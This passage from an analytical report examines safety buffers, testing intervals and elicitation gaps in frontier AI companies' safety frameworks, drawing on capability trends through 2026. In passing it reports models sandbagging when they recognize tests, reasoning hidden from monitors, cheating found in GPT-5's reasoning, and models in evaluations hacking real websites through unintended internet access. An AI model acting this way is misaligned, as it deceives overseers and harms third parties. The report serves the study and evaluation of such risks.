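For AI research, Anthropic used an easier skill as a buffer. It considered a model safely below its thresholds for automating research if the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would begin testing for the thresholds themselves and aim to have its ASL-3 security finished or nearly finished. Testers can observe when a model reaches this milestone, which they can't do with a 6x buffer, but they can't infer from it how many months remain before the model reaches the danger level.

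The LessWrong critic thought six months was fine for now, but worried about relying on six-month-old tests once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. Testing the final model before release would be safer, though the critic recognized that it delays the release and gives companies a reason to rush. The critic also objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, without saying how often.

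### The intervals other companies chose

OpenAI (2023) set a shorter interval in its first Preparedness Framework, which called for tests at every 2x increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed for tests at every 6x increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The South Korean internet company NAVER aims to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. In the passage METR quotes, NAVER treats the amount of compute as one indicator of performance.

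Anthropic's 6x was a buffer, while Google DeepMind's 6x was an interval between evaluations. A larger buffer makes a scheme more cautious and a longer interval makes it less so, because the worst-case margin is the buffer divided by the interval. With a 6x buffer, checks at every 2x would always leave a margin of at least 3x, or six months at the ordinary rate, while checks at every 6x could leave none. To match the 1.5x margin in Anthropic's scheme, OpenAI would have needed a buffer of 3x and Google DeepMind one of 9x. Neither company gave a number for its buffer, so the intervals alone don't show which of the three was the most careful.

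Where a company set both a time interval and an effective-compute interval, the time interval would usually have made an evaluation due first. Effective compute would have to grow at 256x a year to rise 4x within three months, and at almost 1,300x a year to rise 6x in that time. The compute rule therefore matters mainly during a large training run, or if AI progress becomes far faster than it has been.

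*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on their commitments about how often to test. Anthropic scored 100 percent for the version of its policy with 4x and six months, because it specified both kinds of interval. NAVER scored 90 percent, and seven companies scored 10 percent or less. The scores reflect whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was adequate, so Anthropic got full marks after it had given up the buffer that its interval was originally designed to fit.

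### The rules in late 2026

The three companies that had set compute intervals by mid-2024 have all since moved to other rules. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table gives the rules that METR collected in December 2025.

| Company | First rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4x and three months | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses of some models |
| OpenAI | 2x | Each frontier model planned for release, and certain other large gains in capability or changes in how a model is deployed |
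| Google DeepMind | 6x and three months | The first release of a new frontier model, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |

Only Anthropic and NAVER still had a multiple of this kind in METR's comparison, and Anthropic's current version has none. NAVER therefore appears to be the only one of the twelve companies with a growth-based interval, which it describes as a goal. None of the twelve appears to have a numerical buffer. Fixed periods have lasted better than growth-based intervals. Microsoft runs a preliminary assessment at least every six months, as well as during and after the main training run and before release. G42 promises internal reports on its capability evaluations at least every six months.

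OpenAI's rule comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Rules based on events, such as a release or a large gain in performance, have the advantage that they can cover changes that might not affect effective compute at all. OpenAI's rule covers letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing its weights, and some AI agents that only the company's own staff use. But these rules put no upper limit on growth between tests. If a company tests each model when it is finished, its interval is the gap between one model and the next. A 10x gap would exceed Anthropic's entire old buffer without breaking the company's commitment.

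Anthropic now publishes risk reports, which cover a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model that goes into use the day after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months, during which effective compute grows 3.6x at the ordinary rate and 13x at double that rate.

The policy narrows this gap by requiring separate analyses between reports. One is due when Anthropic publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. Another is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. At the ordinary rate, effective compute grows only 1.2x in 30 days, so this deadline could be tighter than any in the 2023 policy.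 But the 30 days start only once Anthropic makes that determination, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

The new reports also cover fewer situations than the old tests did. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test models during training. A risk report has to cover only publicly deployed models and certain internally deployed ones, so it can leave out a model still in training. The extra analysis of internal models is limited to misalignment and automated research. Anthropic may well test for weapons skills earlier, but the reporting schedule doesn't require it, even though thieves could already steal the weights at that stage.

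Regulators have mostly chosen calendar intervals as well. The European code of practice, as METR quotes it, requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. It also requires lighter tests at suitable points, which companies may define by time, training compute or several other measures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

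A calendar interval becomes less cautious as progress speeds up. Six months allows 3x growth in effective compute at the ordinary rate and 9x at double speed, while an interval set at 4x growth brings the next test forward. However, a calendar interval is much easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can see whether a report came out on time, while companies rarely publish the data needed to calculate effective compute. Even the external reviewers of Anthropic's reports may not disclose confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

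Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the 6x buffer applies less to the 4x interval. Nobody could measure how far a model was from a danger level it had not reached, but Anthropic could estimate how much the model had grown since its last test. The company kept the 4x rule for more than a year after dropping the buffer.

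## Why tests can understate what a model can do

A buffer has to cover mistakes in measurement as well as growth. The margins worked out so far assume that testers measure each model's ability correctly. In Anthropic's original scheme, a model could be just under the trigger at one check, grow 4x before the next, and still be 1.5x short of the danger level. But if testers missed some of the model's ability and put it at 1 unit of effective compute when it was really at 1.5, the same growth would take it to 6, which is the danger level. The error matters even if training stops, because a model that can do more than its score suggests is already closer to the danger level.

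### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites an observation by the research group Apollo Research that models often fail a task when given only a bare question, but succeed with tools or with scaffolding, which is software that organizes a model's work into steps. According to *Frontier Lag*, a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the test setup is only a claim about that setup.

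The length of the test also matters for weapons advice. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would add to the risk mostly by helping with long processes over many conversations. A tester who asks a few hundred separate questions learns little about what a patient person could get from the same model over six months.

Some later gains are new abilities, which no test could have found. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes further training that makes a model more likely to do what it already could from further training that expands what it can do. Only gains from the first kind of training reflect a measurement error in the earlier test. But a developer worried about theft has to allow for both kinds, since someone with the weights can attempt either.

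Models can also recognize that they are in a test and behave differently, which may include doing worse on purpose.

### Gains after training, measured in compute

Comparing a buffer with the elicitation gap requires measuring both in the same unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) provides one, called the compute-equivalent gain. The gain from giving a model an improvement, such as a web browser, is C′ ÷ C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the estimated compute needed to train a model that performs as well without the improvement.

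The estimates of how much training compute an enhancement is worth come from published results, not new experiments, and are often only lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, was a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The tools therefore improved its results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. They didn't help with translation, even though one of them was a translator.

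The survey covered improvements of several sorts:

| Improvement | Gain in equivalent training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Training it to use a web browser | More than 13x on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
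| Agent software that plans, tests and revises its code | More than 10x on a coding benchmark | None | About 80x |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26x on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200x |
| Training it to follow instructions | More than 3,900x at following instructions, nothing on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements were worth more than 5x, and some more than 20x. The one-time cost was typically less than 1 percent of the cost of the original training.

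These improvements are large relative to a 6x buffer. If testers place a model exactly at the trigger and someone then finds a 5x improvement they hadn't used, only 1.2x of the buffer is left. A 20x improvement would put the model 3.3x past the danger level. Either improvement could arrive in an afternoon, whereas at the ordinary rate of progress used earlier, effective compute takes about nine months to grow 5x and about sixteen months to grow 20x.

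Buffers could have been smaller than 20x if testers used the known improvements themselves, because the buffer would no longer have to cover those improvements. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model already required this, since it included anything the best known techniques could bring out for under 1 percent of the training cost. Most of the surveyed improvements cost less than that. If testers had followed the definition fully, the buffer would have had to cover only techniques that nobody had found yet. But Anthropic conceded in its first-year review that some of its tests had left out step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts, both of which are in the table.

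The figures are also less precise than they look. Davidson and colleagues didn't have high confidence in any single estimate, and they found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in more recent models. The gains apply to particular benchmarks, often ones that a technique's inventors chose to report, and may not carry over to other subjects. For example, learning to use a calculator doesn't make a model better at virology.

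The gains could also be larger than estimated, because many of the estimates are minimums and researchers can combine several improvements, although nobody knew how far the gains would add up. Scaffolding also let models do things that a bare model couldn't do at all, such as planning and running chemical syntheses with laboratory robots. Such gains can't be expressed as a multiple of compute, so Davidson's group left many of these cases without an estimate. The group suggested starting protective measures at a capability level below the one considered hazardous, which is what this report calls a safety buffer.

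### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The survey is now dated because its models come from the years around GPT-3, and developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their products. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, found the existing data insufficient for forecasting. It listed problems with the unit and reliance on an ill-defined "average task" among the limitations of its own analysis, and it called for experiments on tasks close to the dangerous ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures compute-equivalent gains by experiment, but for changes to how a small model is trained rather than for post-training enhancements.

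Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made the gap between test results and what a model can do harder to express as one number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that users can often get better results by paying for more computation while the model runs. The size of the gap then depends on the attacker's budget. The same assessment gave one company a score of only 25 percent for explaining how it allows for gains after training. The company had said it might test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress made its "safety buffer" inadequate, but had said little about which improvements it assumed.

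More recent evidence usually concerns single tests and is rarely expressed as a multiple of compute. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose good moments for rare harmful actions. The testers under-elicited the model badly enough to undermine their confidence in the result, and they had no other test. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* recommends assuming that future models have this ability, which seems right when the only available test has failed.

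METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately underperforming, and it also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading, an assurance that an outside tester can't get from scores alone.

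Two tests can also give different pictures of how much a model has improved on earlier ones. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model it called Model 2. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it was only about a month of normal progress ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on a general capability index. A developer relying on that index alone would have seen very little change. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Thezvi guessed that the index understated Model 2, perhaps because Anthropic had built it for internal work rather than general use. The research test may be noisy, however, since the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 percent, above Mythos 5.

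### Unfinished models and saturated tests

Testing a model partway through training widens the gap by an amount that varies from task to task. The figures for instruction training suggest why, since that one late step helped as much as thousands of times the compute on some tasks and not at all on others. A half-trained model might therefore do about as well as the finished one on multiple-choice biology questions, yet be hopeless at coaching a novice through a procedure. No single correction factor could turn its scores into a forecast for the finished model. Testers can instead take a copy, give it a shortened version of the later training, and test that. This takes some weeks' work and narrows the gap, but the result still leaves out whatever the full version of that training adds.

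Tests can also be too easy. A test is *saturated* when every new model scores near the top. Suppose one model solves 96 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 98. The successor may be slightly better or far better, but the test can't show which because no model can score above 100.

By early 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had also cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR (2026) thought it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Once tests saturate, a developer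 has to rely on judgments like those in the survey or spend months building harder tests.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One success can show that a model has a dangerous capability. If novices with the model's help complete a task as hard as making a pathogen, and novices without it don't, the testers have *ruled in* the capability. To *rule out* the capability, they need to show that the model would fail even with the best help a plausible attacker could give it, so a model's failure on a test is weak evidence if the testers made little effort to help it succeed.

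Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. A model without it always fails the test, and weak elicitation makes a model with it fail 30 percent of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.20 × 0.30 ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 7 percent.

If better testers miss the capability only 5 percent of the time, a failed test lowers the estimate to about 1 percent. If every dangerous model passes an easy test, but 90 percent of harmless models do too, a pass raises the estimate only from 20 percent to 22. Failing under weak testing or passing an easy test doesn't settle whether the model has the capability, so a developer can finish a long round of tests without knowing.

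A commitment therefore needs a default for when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's rule, for example, requires safeguards until testers can rule the capability out. Developers increasingly had to use such a default. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing its Astra model because it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability.

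### The ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4

In a well-documented case, Anthropic activated ASL-3 without confirming that its model had crossed the relevant danger level. That level covered models that could "significantly assist" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in obtaining, producing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below that level to release it under the older ASL-2 protections. But the model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to soon approach or cross the threshold. After the release, it decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next top model whether or not that model reached the threshold. It wanted the safeguards in place before they were required, and it expected the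 first version to need fixes that it could only start making once the safeguards were running.

The tests of Claude Opus 4 then gave Anthropic more reason for caution. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks that stand in for weapons work. It also did better on tasks about acquiring a virus, behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers, and was better at using tools and working through long tasks. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come near the threshold, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

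These results showed that Opus 4 was better than related models, but not how far it was from the danger level. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but had not determined whether it did. It added that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up.

Anthropic announced the activation of the safeguards on May 22, 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The burden on users was fairly small because the new classifiers at first blocked only material related to biological weapons, although the threshold also covered other kinds of weapons, and vetted organizations could get exemptions for legitimate work. Adding unnecessary safeguards would mean some extra computing costs and some blocked biology questions, while leaving out necessary ones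 might have meant giving the public a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The second mistake would be so much worse that even a 7 percent chance that the safeguards were needed would have justified activating them.

Critics disputed whether the episode showed the policy working. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, accused the company of retreating from its promises and emphasized that such plans were voluntary. It objected more to how firm the commitments were than to how Opus 4 was protected. The accusation was easier to believe because Anthropic had put a revised policy into effect eight days earlier, on May 14.

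A different criticism implies that the industry's safeguards came too late. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. Its counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success with chemistry doesn't show that novices can grow viruses. But if the general argument is right, a model that fails a test of hands-on coaching may still be dangerous, and the companies have set the threshold for danger too high.

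Anthropic later counted the safeguards among the policy's successes, because having to comply with ASL-3 had pushed it to develop better classifiers. This is fair, although the rule was easier to follow because the safeguards were nearly ready.

### The limits Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026

Fifteen months later Anthropic still hadn't replaced the presumption with a clear finding. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it was acting as though its models had crossed the lower chemical and biological threshold, while its task-based tests were saturating. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy change that suits this situation. Since February 2026 the policy has put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

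In its chapter on models acting against their developers' wishes, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limits on what the tests can show: models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognize tests more often than the company thinks. Covert capabilities include reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's written thoughts and actions that monitors don't notice.

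Much of the argument in that chapter depends on models lacking those abilities, and Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if models had them. Thezvi objects that the evidence that models lack them comes from tests, and a model that was good at hiding its abilities might hide them there too. Thezvi still thinks models probably lack them for now. The objection gets stronger as models improve, because the same test results would then be less reassuring.

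Testers can also fail to notice what a model has already done. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. Better prompting would not have helped, because the models had already shown the ability and the logs had recorded it.

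On automated research, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, but that it was "less confident" in this assessment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios reports that this was because the tests no longer registered further increases in ability. METR had access to a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

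## How unevenly capabilities grow between checks

The margins so far assume that effective compute grows steadily and that capability rises along with it. Real models improve in uneven steps, and a developer learns how large a step was only when it tests the next model. If one step is much larger than usual, capability can go from below the trigger to past the danger level between two checks, even if both checks are accurate.

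### What counts as a jump

A *jump* is a gain between two checks that is larger than the earlier trend and its usual scatter predict. The trend is a line through past scores, and the scatter is how far individual models' scores tend to be from that line.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. For each date, Epoch gives a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90 percent of the time. For mid-November 2026, the trend is 168 and the range is about 164 to 174. A record-setting model that scored 171 then would be above the trend but unremarkable, while a score of 176 would count as a jump, because only about one in twenty record-setting models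 should score above 174 if progress follows its usual pattern.

Dividing a score's distance from the line by the rate of growth converts a jump into months. A score of 176 is 8 points above the line, so at 14 points a year the model would be almost seven months ahead of schedule. A model at the top of the normal range would be about five months ahead, so a forecast from this index can be several months off even when the model's score is within that range.

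A developer worried about missing a jump could use a range narrower than 90 percent and accept more false alarms. The range has to come from earlier models only, because including the new model would pull the line toward it and make the jump look smaller.

### What else can make a score leap

A large gain may be the start of faster steady growth, and it is hard to recognize this at the time. Epoch's line for older, non-reasoning models rose only 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored about 4 points above that line, which was still within the normal range. Three months later o1 scored more than 8 points above it, roughly 16 months ahead of the old trend and well outside the range. (Epoch drew the old line using models released as late as February 2025, so nobody could have run exactly this check when o1 came out.)

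Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the curve that best described the data combined a one-off jump with growth two to three times as fast as before. In December 2024, a developer could have seen that o1 was above the earlier trend, but not that later models would move further and further above it. A one-off jump uses up part of the buffer once, while faster growth shortens the lead time before every later threshold. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR has since reported faster progress at Anthropic, though the reasons for it are uncertain.

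A jump can also affect just one skill. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Hacking ability could therefore rise sharply while a general index barely changes, and only a separate series of hacking scores would show the jump.

Sometimes the leap comes from how a test is scored. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time and can't retry would complete the whole attack only 3 percent of the time. If its success rate on each step rose to 98 percent, it would complete the attack 52 percent of the time. This modest improvement at each step would look like a leap to anyone counting only completed attacks. The model would still be far more dangerous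 to the company under attack, so the step-by-step figures are useful mainly as a warning.

Finally, the two checks may be far apart. If progress stays on trend, two models released a year apart should differ by about 14 points on Epoch's index, which is a large gain. Outside testers can also create long gaps. METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one such evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some models. A gain that builds up over a long gap uses as much of the buffer as a sudden jump of the same size, but the developer can predict it and can prevent the gap by testing more often.

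### The assumption of rough continuity

Periodic checks work only if capability doesn't usually leap past the whole buffer in one step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) states a version of this premise. Its "approximate continuity assumption" is, roughly, that general AI capabilities will not leap ahead without a comparable increase in the computation, research effort and data that go into them.

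The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities can grow in calendar time. If AI systems did most of the research, ten years' worth of research effort might fit into one year. Capabilities could then grow much faster without violating the assumption, because the inputs would have grown just as fast.

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies heavily on the assumption that progress is roughly continuous. If it is, the company can try its safety methods on today's models, then find and correct the mistaken beliefs behind those methods in time as models improve. The methods don't have to work on an arbitrarily capable system from the start. If the assumption fails, a developer might never train a model whose abilities fall inside the safety buffer, and the trigger would go off only after a model had passed the danger level. Google DeepMind still looks ahead despite assuming continuity, and it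 says that safety margins must be wider when improvements are less predictable.

The continuity assumption supports spacing tests by effective compute better than spacing them by calendar time, because it doesn't limit how much progress can happen in six months. Even if capabilities grow continuously, a company that tests only finished models may find a very large gain from one model to the next.

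If-then commitments cover particular skills, and a dangerous one could appear quite suddenly even while general capability grows smoothly. Researchers have argued about that possibility for years.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues listed dozens of apparently emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply beyond a certain size.

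Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent cases appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how far each was from the right one, the improvement looked smooth.

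This explained many past surprises well, but it didn't give developers a forecast. A smooth curve helps only if someone knows beforehand which partial score to track and what value means danger. The partial score for a long hacking attack might be the number of steps completed, but it is much less obvious what to count when a model coaches a novice through growing a virus.

Later work made some skills more predictable. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, compared many public models and found that several supposedly emergent skills followed a smooth S-shaped curve. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its results on simpler benchmarks. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the skill appear earlier, and used the results to predict when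 it would appear without that training. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the skill.

Fourfold growth, which was Anthropic's old evaluation interval, would give about 7.6 months of warning at the ordinary rate. But both papers predicted performance on ordinary benchmarks rather than dangerous skills, so the researchers could check their predictions against models that already had the skill. No such check is possible for a danger level that no model has reached.

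### Measured trends and their scatter

Three public series follow leading models closely enough to show a trend and how reliable it is. Epoch's index covers general capability. METR and AISI both measure a *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. METR measures it mostly on software tasks, and AISI on cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI calculated both doubling times below, for 80 percent reliability, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

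| Series | Trend since late 2024 | Stability of the trend | Limit of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general capability | Up 14 points a year | All 13 record-setting models within about 2 points of the line | Data from September 1, 2026 |
| METR, software tasks | Doubles every 4.2 months | 4.0 months with Claude Mythos Preview included | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| AISI, cyber tasks | Doubled every 4.7 months until February 2026 | 4.1 to 5.0 months if any one model is left out | Longest task takes 12 hours |

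Epoch's series is very regular. Two points are less than two months of growth, so none of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 was a jump relative to the newer trend. Epoch's range for the next model is wider than two points because the scores and the slope of the line are uncertain. This regularity fits the continuity assumption but is only indirect evidence for it, because the chart shows capability against time, while the assumption is about inputs that companies mostly keep secret.

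Time horizons are less certain than their steady doubling suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 4.2 months, that is about five months of progress. METR's chart is therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to how far they are from a particular danger level.

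Equal multiples don't always mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model that moved through this easy range quickly would appear to jump. This can't explain the large gains in software tasks in 2026, because the leading models were already past that range.

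METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026. It concludes that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

AISI's cyber series has been the most erratic. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months. No single model had much influence on the new estimate, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then landed far above the trend line, so this kind of robustness doesn't guarantee that a trend will predict the next model.

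AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 4.7 months, horizons would have reached a little over 40 minutes by late April 2026. But Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more. Reaching eight hours would have taken about three and a half more doublings, which puts Mythos Preview roughly 16 months ahead of that pace. The true lead was probably smaller, because six tasks is a very small sample and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

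This looks like a jump in one dangerous skill. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on Epoch's general index, slightly below the trend line for its release date, so a company that used the index to decide when to test for hacking ability would have had no special reason to hurry.

Capabilities also improved between versions of the same model. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. A developer that tests only the first version of each model could miss an improvement like this.

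Another large gain came in the second half of the year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every completed run, as did GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do, not what ordinary users could get from them. Some of the contrast may come from the scoring, which counts a run as solved only if the attack succeeds. The practical change was still large, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC had helped AISI design its harder tests, so its view isn't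 fully independent evidence.

Jumps may be more likely in hacking than in biology. Epoch found its clearest accelerations in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts. A computer can likewise check whether a practice attack worked, but not whether a novice has learned to grow a virus. Epoch's fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks with no outside tools and only five attempts each, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had little early data for it.

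### From under 1 percent to 70 percent on ARC-AGI-3

One of the largest gains of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it does this compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, the best model scored 0.50 percent, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The table shows scores on the foundation's standard setup.

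| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3%, on the public games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The May and June scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from OpenAI, and the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Thezvi quoted the November result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

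Expressing this gain in months requires an earlier trend, and there was little earlier progress to measure. Treating the scores as success rates gives a crude estimate. The odds of success tripled between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released less than four months apart. At that pace, going from 1.5 percent to 62.7 percent would have taken about 16 months, but it took a little over three. The next step, to 70.3 percent, would have taken only about one month at the same pace. This looks more like a single leap than a lasting change of pace, but two scores close to zero are a poor basis for a trend.

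The test setup also had a large effect. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, to 38.3 percent, by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a similar setup. ARC Prize also reworded its standard prompt around June to invite models to carry information forward, so the scores in the table may not be strictly comparable. However, a change in wording is unlikely to explain a rise from 1.5 to 62.7 percent.

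The leap probably came partly from the way models succeed at these games. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A model that almost understands a game may therefore score close to zero, and a small improvement in understanding can raise its score sharply. ARC Prize still thought the improvement was real and called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

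These games are small and have fixed rules, so winning them isn't dangerous in itself, and no plausible danger level is defined by them. They are indirectly relevant to danger because someone attacking an unfamiliar network also has to explore it and work out how it behaves. GPT-6 Astra made its leaps on ARC-AGI-3 and Zero Energy in the same release. The two gains may have a common cause, but one model is not enough to establish that. A developer that saw such a leap on a harmless test would have good reason to run its tests for dangerous skills sooner.

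### Kimi's gain on a hacking test

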